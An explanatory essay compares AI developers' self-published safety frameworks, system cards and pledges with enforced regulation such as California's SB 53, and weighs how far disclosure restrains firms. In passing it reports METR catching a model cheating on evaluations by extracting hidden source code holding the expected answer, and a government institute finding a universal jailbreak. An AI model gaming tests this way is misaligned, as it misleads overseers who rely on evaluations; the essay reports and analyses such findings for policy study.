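# Safety Reports and Voluntary Disclosure by AI Firms, Compared with Enforced Regulation

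## What AI firms publish about safety, and how that differs from regulation

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence models, tell the public about the dangers of those models mainly through documents they write themselves. The severe dangers at issue are that a model could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon, break into computer systems, or escape its developer's control. Under regulation in the ordinary sense, by contrast, a public authority sets binding rules on conduct, checks whether firms follow them, and can punish or stop a firm that does not.

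In the United States, most existing law on these dangers falls between voluntary disclosure and enforced regulation. California, New York and Illinois have passed statutes built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). These laws mostly require firms to publish information but let each firm set its own level of safety. People disagree about whether publishing changes what a company does when rivals and investors are pushing it to move fast.

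### The four kinds of document

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which model capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. In 2026, California law requires large developers to review their frameworks every year. These frameworks cover risk thresholds, safeguards, the firm's internal use of its own models, and the protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need to run it).

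A system card is the report a company publishes with a model, giving test results, known risks and safeguards. California's disclosure law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), requires a "transparency report" with each new frontier model and allows a system card to serve as that report, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's official bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025). A large developer's 2026 card therefore also has to summarise the firm's assessments of catastrophic risk and how far outsiders took part in them.

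A public pledge, or voluntary commitment, is a promise that no law obliges the firm to make or keep. A 2026 example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's survey of the field, counts it among the voluntary, industry-led safeguards that the administration prefers.

An incident report is a notice to the public or an authority that a model caused, or nearly caused, serious harm. In 2026, a firm either publishes the report voluntarily or files it with California's Office of Emergency Services. The state's public records law does not require the office to release these filings, but the office may share individual reports after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. From 2027, it must also give the legislature and the governor an anonymised yearly summary.

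The safety framework is the most important document here because it determines which assessments the system card summarises and sets the thresholds for interpreting the results. The firm chose those thresholds itself. Readers can compare the card with the framework to check whether the firm did what it said it would do, but this gives them no external standard for judging whether that was enough.

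### Six steps of control

It helps to sort controls by how much they take out of the firm's hands. The table runs from the weakest to the strongest.

| Step | Who writes the rule | Who checks | What happens on a breach | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary statement | The firm | The firm | Bad press, perhaps; the firm can also rewrite the rule | Anthropic's first safety framework, 2023 |
| Public pledge to a government | Firms and officials together | Nobody has the duty; researchers and journalists sometimes do it | Embarrassment | White House pledges, 2023; Seoul pledges, 2024 |
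| Mandated disclosure | Lawmakers list the topics; the firm supplies the content | A state authority | A civil penalty for failing to publish or for misleading statements | California's SB 53 |
| Disclosure checked by an auditor | As above | An outside auditor, then the authority | The auditor reports it, which gives the authority something to act on | Illinois's SB 315, with audits from 2028 |
| Binding safety standard | Lawmakers or an agency | The authority, often with auditors | Penalties, damages, a court order to stop | California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 |
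| Licence needed before release | An agency | The agency, in advance | No licence, no release; releasing anyway is the offence | None for frontier models in the United States |

The first two steps depend on the firm's good will, and firms sometimes show it. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because it was so good at finding security holes in software, and gave it only to a vetted group of organisations. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules and pledges published by the Washington research institute CSIS, Laura Caroli and Aalok Mehta note that this was consistent with what Anthropic had promised governments in Seoul, but that no authority could have compelled Anthropic to do this and another company might have decided otherwise.

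When a firm makes a pledge to a government, the government witnesses the promise, but the pledge adds little else. The Seoul text, which a policy archive reproduces as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), allows a firm to change its approach over time as long as it publicly explains why. On a literal reading, a company could loosen its framework, publish its reasons and still keep its pledge.

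Mandated disclosure combines rules written by companies with legal enforcement. SB 53 lists the topics a large developer's framework must cover but sets no other standard for its contents. The law requires the developer to comply with its own framework and forbids materially false statements about that compliance. This gives the company's rules some legal force, but the company can change them if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can bring a case. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit*, a critique of the law, suggests that this sum may be trivial for firms of this size.

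An audit of disclosure alone can establish that a firm ran the tests it described, but not whether those were the right tests. Illinois is the first of the three states to require outside checks. Earlier drafts of the California and New York laws also required them, but both states removed the requirement, New York after what CSIS calls fierce opposition.

Under a binding standard, a developer has to make its model safe enough to release, not just publish information about it. The most detailed example is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). It would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or enabling critical harm, meaning mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, at least $500 million of damage from certain cyberattacks or crimes, or something comparably grave. Developers would also have needed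 to be able to shut a model down promptly and, from 2026, to have a yearly outside audit. For a violation that did harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 percent for a repeat violation. Since the bill covered newly trained models that cost more than $100 million in computing, the maximum penalties for those models would have been at least $10 million and $30 million.

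SB 1047 would have let developers choose their own testing procedures, so the Stanford critique overstates the bill's strictness when it says the bill banned models that failed "defined safety tests". A court judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have considered, among other things, how its safety protocol compared with those of its rivals, which means that even this much tougher law would have relied on documents that firms write.

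Unlike a standard, which leaves the authority to show that something is wrong, a licence requires the firm to satisfy the agency before it can release a model. If the agency does nothing, the model stays unreleased. OpenAI argued publicly for licensing in 2023. The idea came back after Mythos, when Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, spoke of an executive order under which powerful models would reach the public only once "proven safe". The order issued in June 2026 instead set up a voluntary scheme for sharing models with the government before release.

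Anthropic's draft federal law includes a power to stop a model's release that is very different from a licensing system. According to the law firm Baker Botts in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the Department of Commerce could try to block a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge. The risk would have to be near-term and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. It would also have to threaten either more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people.

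The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to do more than publish information. They must evaluate their models, assess and mitigate risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity. But the Act words these duties broadly and leaves the detail to a voluntary code of practice.

### How publication became the main tool

On 21 July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments at the White House. Their promises, recorded in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), included testing systems before release, partly through independent experts, and reporting publicly on the systems' capabilities, limitations and unsuitable uses. Officials said they were also preparing an executive order and would pursue legislation. When eight more companies signed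 in September, the White House called the commitments "an important bridge to government action" in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

The first company framework, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), took effect the same month, on 19 September. It dealt with catastrophic risks, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage caused directly by an AI model. The idea came from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, and Anthropic says it was the first major AI company to publish such a policy. Anthropic explained the need for the policy with a comparison to cars. If each new car model had some chance of spontaneously developing a dangerous power, such as a rocket boost, the manufacturer would want to keep checking for one and decide beforehand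 what to do if it found one. OpenAI published its own version, the Preparedness Framework, that December.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments secured a wider commitment to this practice. Sixteen organisations agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France. Each would set thresholds of intolerable risk and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. The number of signatories later reached twenty. One outside tracker, cited by CSIS, gave every leading developer except Anthropic a C or worse for keeping these promises.

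California's legislature then tried to set a binding standard by passing SB 1047 at the end of August 2024, but the governor, Newsom (2024), vetoed it on 29 September. His main objection was that the bill selected models by the cost and computing power of their training. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security", while smaller specialised models might prove as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and applied stringent standards to even the basic functions of large systems. He still wrote that safety protocols had to be adopted and that consequences for bad actors must be "clear and enforceable", and he did not say that regulation should wait for a disaster.

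Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. The new law uses the same computing threshold as the old bill, 10²⁶ operations, and reserves its fuller duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it too targets only the largest developers. That makes it hard to believe that the size threshold decided the veto, although industry had heavily opposed SB 1047, and a report on frontier AI policy that Newsom had commissioned came out between the two bills. SB 53 omits the substantive requirements of SB 1047, including the ban on unreasonably risky releases, the shutdown capability and the compulsory audit. Before passing SB 53, the legislature also removed an audit requirement due to start in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

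New York followed with its RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and in force from January 2027. An earlier version included a duty to hold back high-risk models, but lawmakers removed it before the final text. CSIS suspects a lock-in effect, in which other states moved towards the milder California law as a benchmark. The effect is not complete, because Illinois kept its audits.

### The dispute over self-reporting

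Much of the case for starting with disclosure is about information. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, sets out an "evidence dilemma": AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench bad policy, while late ones leave society exposed. Frontier developers hold much of the relevant expertise. So let them design their own safeguards, make them disclose the evidence, give public bodies the means to verify it, and write better rules afterwards. The report calls SB 53 a first step and wants stronger outside evaluation. (One of its writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers OpenAI.)

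After California's governor vetoed SB 1047, the state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber, said the bill would have stifled innovation and that the work of regulating AI properly was at an early stage. Experts told CSIS that even committed European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time.

The opposing view is that firms should not "grade their own homework", as the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio put it when arguing for compulsory outside evaluation. Bengio chaired the group that worked on technical risk mitigation for the European code. The Stanford Law School critique argues that SB 53 requires a company to describe what it is doing but not to prove that it works, and that disclosure restrains companies only when someone can use the disclosed facts to constrain them. It notes that financial disclosure did not prevent the crash of 2008, environmental impact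 statements have not halted ecological damage, and nutrition labels have not ended obesity. These examples show that disclosure did not solve the problems, but it may still have helped. A more useful comparison would be with the same industry before disclosure or without it.

Few people in this debate dispute that the companies know more than the government does, but they disagree about whether regulators should wait for companies to disclose what they know. Waiting does little harm and leads to better rules if disclosure produces honest and useful evidence before a serious accident. But if companies can shape which evidence comes out, waiting lets them supply the factual basis for their own regulation while they benefit commercially from the delay.

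By autumn 2026, some AI firms had joined their critics in calling for stricter regulation. In September, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules, with independent assessment and evaluation gates before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). On 30 November, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic repeated their calls for tighter rules, citing their own recent decisions to pause the testing and release of models that fell short on safety (Grande, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*). Supporters of voluntary measures can cite the pauses as evidence that a company will sometimes stop itself, while supporters of regulation can respond that the decision was still the company's.

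Congress is considering several bills but has passed none. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking one of them, the FRONTIER Act, to expand incident reporting and to override only state laws weaker than the federal one. From January, Democrats will control both chambers under a Republican president. The law firm Crowell & Moring considers the scope and timing of any statute uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

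## How a safety report is made and what outsiders can learn from it

The company that trains a model makes nearly every decision in its system card. It sets a threshold in its safety framework, has staff or contractors test the model, judges whether the model has crossed the threshold, chooses safeguards and publishes the result. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out in September 2026, is a fairly favorable example of what outsiders can learn from a system card, because the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest grade for information sharing. The institute is a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, and it grades AI companies twice a year.

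### One threshold in the Opus 5.5 card

Anthropic's framework separates two levels of danger from chemical and biological weapons. A model at CB-1 can help someone make a known kind of weapon, and a model at CB-2 can help someone make a new kind. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

Anthropic wrote the CB-2 threshold and rewrote it earlier in 2026. The old wording covered models that could "significantly help threat actors" with novel weapons. The new wording requires a model to "functionally substitute for scarce human expertise", meaning the expertise of a few world-leading specialists. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) argues that the new threshold is strictly harder to cross because other kinds of help no longer count. He also points out that Anthropic called the change a revision in the framework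 but a clarification in the Opus 4.8 system card.

Anyone can make that sort of comparison, since both texts are public. But outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic changed the threshold because it had revised its view of how people make such weapons or because one of its models was getting close to the old threshold. A finding that Opus 5.5 falls short of the new threshold also doesn't show whether it would have crossed the old one.

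Anthropic also picks the tests, the version of the model that takes them, and how hard the testers work to draw out its full ability (called elicitation). Outsiders see the results the company reports, so they can't easily tell whether a model lacks an ability or its testers gave up too early. Anthropic acknowledges that current tests cannot find every possible failure before release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026).

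The evidence for the CB-2 verdict in the card's executive summary is a comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had called its most capable model three weeks earlier. Across all the tests, Opus 5.5 "differed only modestly" from Mythos 5.1, and it had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying in that model. The verdict on Opus 5.5 therefore relies on the verdict on Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had reached with some uncertainty, according to its *System Card* (2026) for the earlier model. If Mythos 5.1 really fell short, it is reasonable to infer that Opus 5.5, which performs about the same, does too, but any mistake in the first judgement carries over to the second.

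To dispute the verdict, a reader would need both models' scores on each test, a list of the disqualifying weaknesses with the reason each would stop someone from building a weapon, and some idea of what result would have led Anthropic to the opposite verdict. The executive summary has none of this. Full scores would help, though possibly less than one would hope. In *Claude Opus 5*, his review of the July card for that model, Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic's autonomy tests are saturated, meaning that models score too near the top to be told apart, and that the company is "going on vibes". Where that is true, outsiders who disagree cannot use the scores to support their case.

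Repeating the biology tests is harder still. The version of Opus 5.5 on sale has biological safeguards, which would presumably block many of the relevant questions. Organisations whose research triggers these safeguards can apply to Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, so a biologist who wanted to challenge the verdict would probably need Anthropic's permission to run the tests.

Anthropic announced in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that it had brought in outside testers, including METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. METR looked at a different danger, that AI might greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic concluded that its internal measures did not show AI producing a sustained doubling in the pace of development, and added that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination". METR (2026) describes its work more cautiously. It had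 access to the model for 10 business days, used five tasks, and wrote that it had not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. METR worked unpaid, and Anthropic could review and edit its summary before METR signed off on the final text. Both accounts can be true, but a reader who saw only Anthropic's sentence would probably think the outside test was a stronger check than it was.

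Anthropic then chose the safeguards. Against biological misuse, it applied the same protections as on Claude Fable 5.1, the version of Mythos 5.1 that it offers for general use. Against cyberattacks, it reroutes most security tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8, and runs its filters with a wider margin against jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get past the safeguards. In the card, Anthropic describes the wider margin as temporary while it works to reduce the number of harmless requests the filters block, and the company will decide when to narrow it.

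Outsiders can test safeguards more easily than verdicts, because the model on sale includes the safeguards. Testing them before release is harder. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2026, finding a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of forbidden request, took six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. But the institute could not properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), and OpenAI released the model. The fix may well have worked, but readers had to rely on OpenAI's statement that it did.

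In the last step, the company decides what to publish, and it often has a say in what its outside testers publish too. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post in which METR (2026) described its test of a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol. METR still reported that it had caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had run in the same test set-up, in one case by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Readers can't know whether OpenAI had anything removed from the post.

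### Results before and after safeguards

A test result means little until the reader knows whether the model had its safeguards on. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, a position paper from the research organisation FAR.AI, argue that companies should report both results. Testing a version that refuses nothing gives an estimate of what an attacker could do after stealing the model, jailbreaking it or retraining it to drop its refusals. Testing with the safeguards on gives an estimate of what someone could get out of the product as sold. The two results combine into four cases:

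| | With safeguards, it refuses dangerous requests | With safeguards, it still helps |
|---|---|---|
| **Without safeguards, it has no dangerous ability** | Probably safe to release, even with the weights open to all | Perhaps safe for now, but the company needs better safeguards before its next model |
| **Without safeguards, it has a dangerous ability** | Perhaps safe to offer through a controlled service, if the company protects the weights and limits retraining | Not fit for any release until the safeguards improve |

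If a company reports only that its model refuses harmful requests, outsiders can't judge how much harm a theft of the weights would do. They also can't judge whether the company's safeguards would hold on a later model that is dangerous if the company reports only that the current one is harmless without them.

Bowen and colleagues reviewed company reports on models from 2024 and found that companies rarely gave results both with and without safeguards. OpenAI gave both in detail for its o1 model. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its Claude 3 and 3.5 models, but did not say how often it still refused and reported no results with safeguards on. Google reported results for Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards on. Meta described its tests of Llama 3.1 for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers in one sentence that did not make clear which version it had tested. DeepSeek's model card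 for V3 included no safety evaluation.

They also ran a small demonstration on four models. To estimate raw ability, they used about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, mild enough that the models almost never refused. To test the safeguards, they had an AI model rewrite these as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a filter classed as unsafe. GPT-4o and o1 both scored 70 to 75 percent on ability, but GPT-4o complied with half of the unsafe requests and o1 with 10 to 15 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 55 percent on ability and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45 percent, and both complied about as rarely as o1.

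The conclusions to draw from these numbers depend on the highest ability score one considers acceptable. If the limit is 60 percent, GPT-4o needs stronger safeguards before any release, o1 could be released through a controlled service, and the other two might be safe even with open weights. If the limit is 80 percent, all four might be fit for release. The sample is small (10 to 15 percent of 39 requests is about four to six), and Bowen and colleagues do not present the results as safety verdicts.

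Bowen and colleagues argue that safety tests should inform planning for more capable models and for the worst case, as well as the decision to release. They are answering the objection that a company can stop testing once it has shown either that the model can't do the dangerous thing or that it reliably refuses to. Their answer seems right, although it describes what a government wants from a report better than what a company needs to ship a product. Making a version of the model that refuses nothing also creates a risk that someone will steal it. Bowen and colleagues think tight security can handle this risk. They would have companies give the details to trusted government bodies and tell the public at least whether a model had crossed each threshold.

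Companies now do more testing without safeguards. Anthropic ran a version of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training through a simulated covert influence campaign, and OpenAI gave METR both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, apparently one without guardrails. But a result from testing without safeguards is still easy to misread on its own. Anthropic also tested Opus 5.5 as an agent, carrying out computer tasks by itself, without the extra safeguards used in production. It refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. This is useful to know and somewhat alarming, but customers can't infer from it how often the finished product refuses.

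### Tests that differ, and reports that come late or never

Even two careful safety reports are hard to compare, because each company chooses its own tests and terms. Bowen and colleagues found that Meta had described some models as tested "without guardrails" although the models still refused requests. Reports also vary in length. Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro in late 2025 was brief, while Anthropic's for Opus 4.5 ran to about 150 pages, and both companies withheld some results, as thezvi notes in *Claude Opus 4.5*.

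A shared test helps outsiders compare models, but it also needs a shared scoring method. METR runs the same suite of software tasks on many companies' models to estimate how long a task each can complete. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate depended heavily on how METR detected and counted the model's cheating.

System cards appear when a model goes on sale, and by then the company's own staff may have been using it for some time. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic judges that catastrophic harm from certain kinds of misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) is more likely to come from use inside the company than from outside use. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before a model spreads through the company instead of afterwards.

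Anthropic's Risk Report partly closes this gap. It is not tied to any one release, and it addresses how far it covers unreleased models and describes how models are reviewed before internal use. Anthropic still decides what to redact. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, but this is not an independent check because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

Some reports have come late or not at all. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in late March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card. Each company gave a reason that depended on a label it had applied itself. Google called its release experimental, and OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

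By 2026 the leading American companies had less room to delay or avoid safety reports. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5, the model's announcement and METR's summary are all dated 22 September. California's SB 53 bases its reporting duty on computing power, so a developer can't avoid that duty by calling a release something else. Even when a report comes out on the day of release, the public reads the evidence after the company has decided to release the model. Some developers also have no safety framework to report against. In mid-2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral to publish a full one.

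### What a score for openness measures

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored AI companies on openness in an index since 2023. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the first edition rated 10 companies on 100 aspects of transparency, from how a company builds a model to how people use it, and that the top scores ranged from 47 to 54. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), covers 13 companies. They averaged 41 out of 100, 17 points lower than in 2024 and 4 points higher than in 2023, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. IBM scored 95, the highest in any edition.

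Stanford University (2025) reports an average score of 40, down 17 points since 2024, but it asks readers to keep the changed criteria in mind. The researchers added indicators, including some on how companies acquire data and monitor use, and made several old ones harder to meet. They also scored some companies for the first time, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI. The fall therefore can't be read as an equal rise in secrecy. The more durable finding is that openness depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritize it, with little sign of incentives that push the whole industry in one direction.

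The Future of Life Institute's index is broader. For the July 2026 edition, a panel of seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June. The institute averaged the grades on a scale where an A is worth 4.0 points and an F is worth 0. Anthropic came first with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Four companies dropped since the previous edition, in winter 2025, and only Meta rose.

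| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Information sharing | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | B- | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | B- | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ | D- | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D | C- | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | D- | D- | F |
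| Mistral | not graded | F | D- | F | F |

Every company scored higher on information sharing than on "existential safety", which here means preparation for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. The three most open companies got B grades for information sharing and D grades for existential safety, so a reader who judged safety by openness would be far too reassured. Openness also matches companies' records on current harms only loosely. Meta scored higher than Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud on information sharing but lower than both on current harms, a category that includes military use as well as safety benchmarks and past incidents.

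Openness may also be easier for companies with less to hide. The Future of Life Institute chose nine companies to grade, mainly because they had the most capable models, and IBM, which scored 95, is not among them. The institute's grade for information sharing also depends partly on whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. A company could do neither and still publish excellent test results.

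Both indexes depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose. The Future of Life Institute writes that it cannot independently verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also has trouble telling a company with poor safety practices from one that merely says little about them. Only five of the nine companies answered its survey. The institute could not assess how much companies invest in protecting their model weights from theft, because they rarely disclose it.

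## How publication is supposed to restrain a firm

Even a complete and accurate system card restrains a firm only if someone reads it and responds in a way that makes the firm lose money or staff or face legal trouble, or if the firm's managers expect that someone will. According to the critique of SB 53 from Stanford Law School, the theory behind disclosure laws is roughly that customers and investors leave a firm that behaves badly, shareholders and the public demand reform, and the firm's concern for its reputation provides much of the enforcement.

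*Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) describes the process as a cycle. A firm provides information, people use it in their choices, and the firm notices the change and responds by reducing the risk. The cycle can break at any step. People may not understand the information or may have no better option, and the firm may misread their reaction or respond without reducing the risk.

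### Who would have to act

| Who acts | What they must know | What they must want | What they must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Which of several competing models is safer | Safety enough to pay more or accept a weaker model | Switch |
| Investors and insurers | How likely the firm is to suffer a large loss | To avoid sharing in that loss | Sell, vote for reform, raise the premium or refuse cover |
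| Employees | Whether the report matches what goes on inside | To put that above pay, shares and loyalty | Object, resign or tell an authority without being ruined |
| Press and voters | That a report shows a danger or a broken promise | To put it ahead of other news and other issues | Publicise it; elect people who will act |
| Rival firms | Where a competitor is weaker than it claims | To compete on safety | Advertise the difference, copy good practice or sue |
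| Courts | What the firm knew and what it told people | Nothing, but a plaintiff must want to sue | Hear the case and order a remedy |
| The firm's own managers | What their tests found | To avoid publishing a bad result | Fix the model or delay it |

Disclosure lets customers put pressure on a firm only if they can switch to a better alternative. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that if every good model relies on the same questionable training data, disclosing this gives buyers no way to avoid it. Buyers who worry about severe risks have a similar problem, since no company in the Future of Life Institute's latest index did well on existential safety.

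Shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, so they don't bear any damage to outsiders beyond that sum. They may even welcome an alarming system card, because a model that can find security holes in any software will also sell. An insurer would probably be more concerned about the risks the card describes, but it pays only for losses that someone can make the developer pay for, and only up to the policy's limit.

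Employees know the most, and SB 53 protects some of them. It requires large developers to set up anonymous reporting channels and forbids retaliation against staff who report a substantial danger with reasonable cause. The protection covers only people whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices that the system card is wrong would have to rely on other laws.

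SB 53 relies heavily on employees and journalists. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group ARI, points out that the law includes no systematic check on whether companies keep their own commitments. That leaves media reports, tips from insiders and the Attorney General's suspicions. Reporters and bloggers can help, as Mowshowitz did by comparing Anthropic's old and new biology thresholds, but they mostly work from documents the company chose to publish.

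Rivals have the expertise that journalists lack. American law also lets a competitor sue over deceptive claims, and Shen and colleagues cite the juice maker POM Wonderful, which sued Coca-Cola over a drink sold as pomegranate juice. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating POM's own health claims at the time. An AI company that attacks a competitor's safety record can expect the same scrutiny of its own. It may also loosen its safeguards after reading that a competitor gets by with weaker ones.

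Courts can restrain a firm only if someone has a right to sue it, and SB 53 gives injured people no such right. Under AB 2013, California's separate law on training data, they can sue only through the state's unfair competition law, and they must show that they lost money because the developer failed to disclose. Shen and colleagues add that an honest disclosure could give a copyright owner the evidence for a much bigger case, so a developer may do better by breaking the disclosure law. Safety reports could create the same temptation, because a report that records a known hazard might later help a victim prove negligence. That risk gives the developer a reason to fix the hazard, but also to describe it vaguely.

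Managers can respond to a risk assessment before any outsider does. A firm that has to publish an assessment has to carry one out, and a senior manager then has to decide whether to release the model with that result attached or hold it back. Weil and colleagues cite chemical companies that cut toxic pollution once they had to disclose it, before the public and press had responded. Frontier developers already test their models, so their managers may learn less from publishing than managers at a company with no safety framework would. Managers who fear a bad result can also ask for a less thorough test.

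### When the buyer does not bear the risk

A more basic problem than customers' ignorance is that most of the benefit of buying from a careful developer goes to others. Suppose a software company is choosing between two coding models that work equally well, and the one from the more careful developer costs $10,000 more a year. Suppose also that buying it, by rewarding care, lowers the yearly chance of an AI-assisted attack by 1 in 100,000, and that such an attack would do $2 billion of damage. On average, the more expensive model prevents $20,000 of harm a year, twice its extra cost. But if the buyer is one of 10,000 firms equally exposed to the attack, its own share of that benefit is $2 a year. It therefore buys the cheaper model, even if it has read both system cards closely and believes them.

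Harm that falls on people who are neither seller nor buyer is an external cost. Calorie counts on menus don't face this problem, because the diner who ignores them is the one who gains weight. Nearly all the dangers that SB 53 addresses are external. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) explains that the law defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from causes such as weapons, cyberattacks carried out with little human supervision, or a model that evades control. Few victims would have had any say in which model the attacker used.

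Some buyers carry part of the risk. A bank that lets an AI agent into its systems wants one that won't delete its records, so it will read the relevant pages of a system card carefully. Publication is therefore likely to do more for reliability than for the safety of third parties. Weil and colleagues say that where harm is spread out, as with pollution, disclosure relies on collective responses, and that the organisations leading them may have their own agendas.

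### Why silence should give a bad firm away

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately published an argument that firms will disclose bad news even when no law makes them. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) summarizes it. The firm with the best result publishes it, so readers conclude that a silent firm has a worse result. The firm with the second-best result then publishes to avoid that suspicion, and so on.

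Suppose safety scores run evenly from 0 to 100. Each firm knows its own score, and readers see it only if the firm publishes. At first, readers judge every silent firm at the average, 50. A firm with a score of 70 loses 20 points of reputation by keeping quiet, so it publishes, and so does every other firm above 50. The firms still silent now have scores between 0 and 50, so readers judge them at 25. Firms between 25 and 50 then publish, the average for silent firms falls to 12.5, and after ten rounds it is about 0.05. At every round, the best silent firm has a score of *t* but readers judge it at *t*/2, so it gains by publishing unless *t* is 0.

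If this worked in practice, a disclosure law would add very little. But the argument holds only under conditions, and two of them, according to the accounting researcher Suijs, are that disclosure is truthful and costs nothing. Readers must also know that the firm has a score, understand it, care about it and think the worst of silence. Relaxing one condition at a time in the same example gives these results:

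| What changes | Which firms stay silent |
|---|---|
| Publishing costs a firm the equivalent of 10 points | Those below 20 |
| Publishing costs the equivalent of 50 points | All of them |
| Half the firms never ran the test, and readers cannot tell which | Those that ran it and scored below about 41 |
| Half the readers always judge silence at 50 | Those below about 33 |

If publishing loses a firm *c* points, it publishes only if its score minus *c* is higher than the score readers assume for silent firms. The best silent firm has a score of *t* and readers judge it at *t*/2, so firms stay silent up to the score where *t* − *c* = *t*/2, or *t* = 2*c*. Even a modest loss of 10 points therefore lets a fifth of the firms stay silent. Some firms also stay silent when publishing loses them no points, if half the readers are too trusting. Those readers judge a silent firm at 50 and the sceptical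 half judge it at about 17, for an average of about 33. A firm that scores below that average looks better if it stays silent than if it publishes.

AI companies only partly meet the condition of truthfulness. SB 53 punishes materially false statements, so an outright lie about a test result is risky. But much of what matters in a system card is a judgement that outsiders can rarely check. Companies also choose different tests, so readers cannot rank the companies from 0 to 100 as the argument requires.

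Writing up the results presumably costs little compared with training a frontier model, but a firm may lose much more from what the write-up reveals to competitors, attackers and plaintiffs. SB 53 lets developers redact information to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Those are good reasons, especially for biology. But careless companies benefit from redaction too, because readers cannot tell whether it protects a legitimate secret or hides a bad result, a test that was never run, or a test run with little effort.

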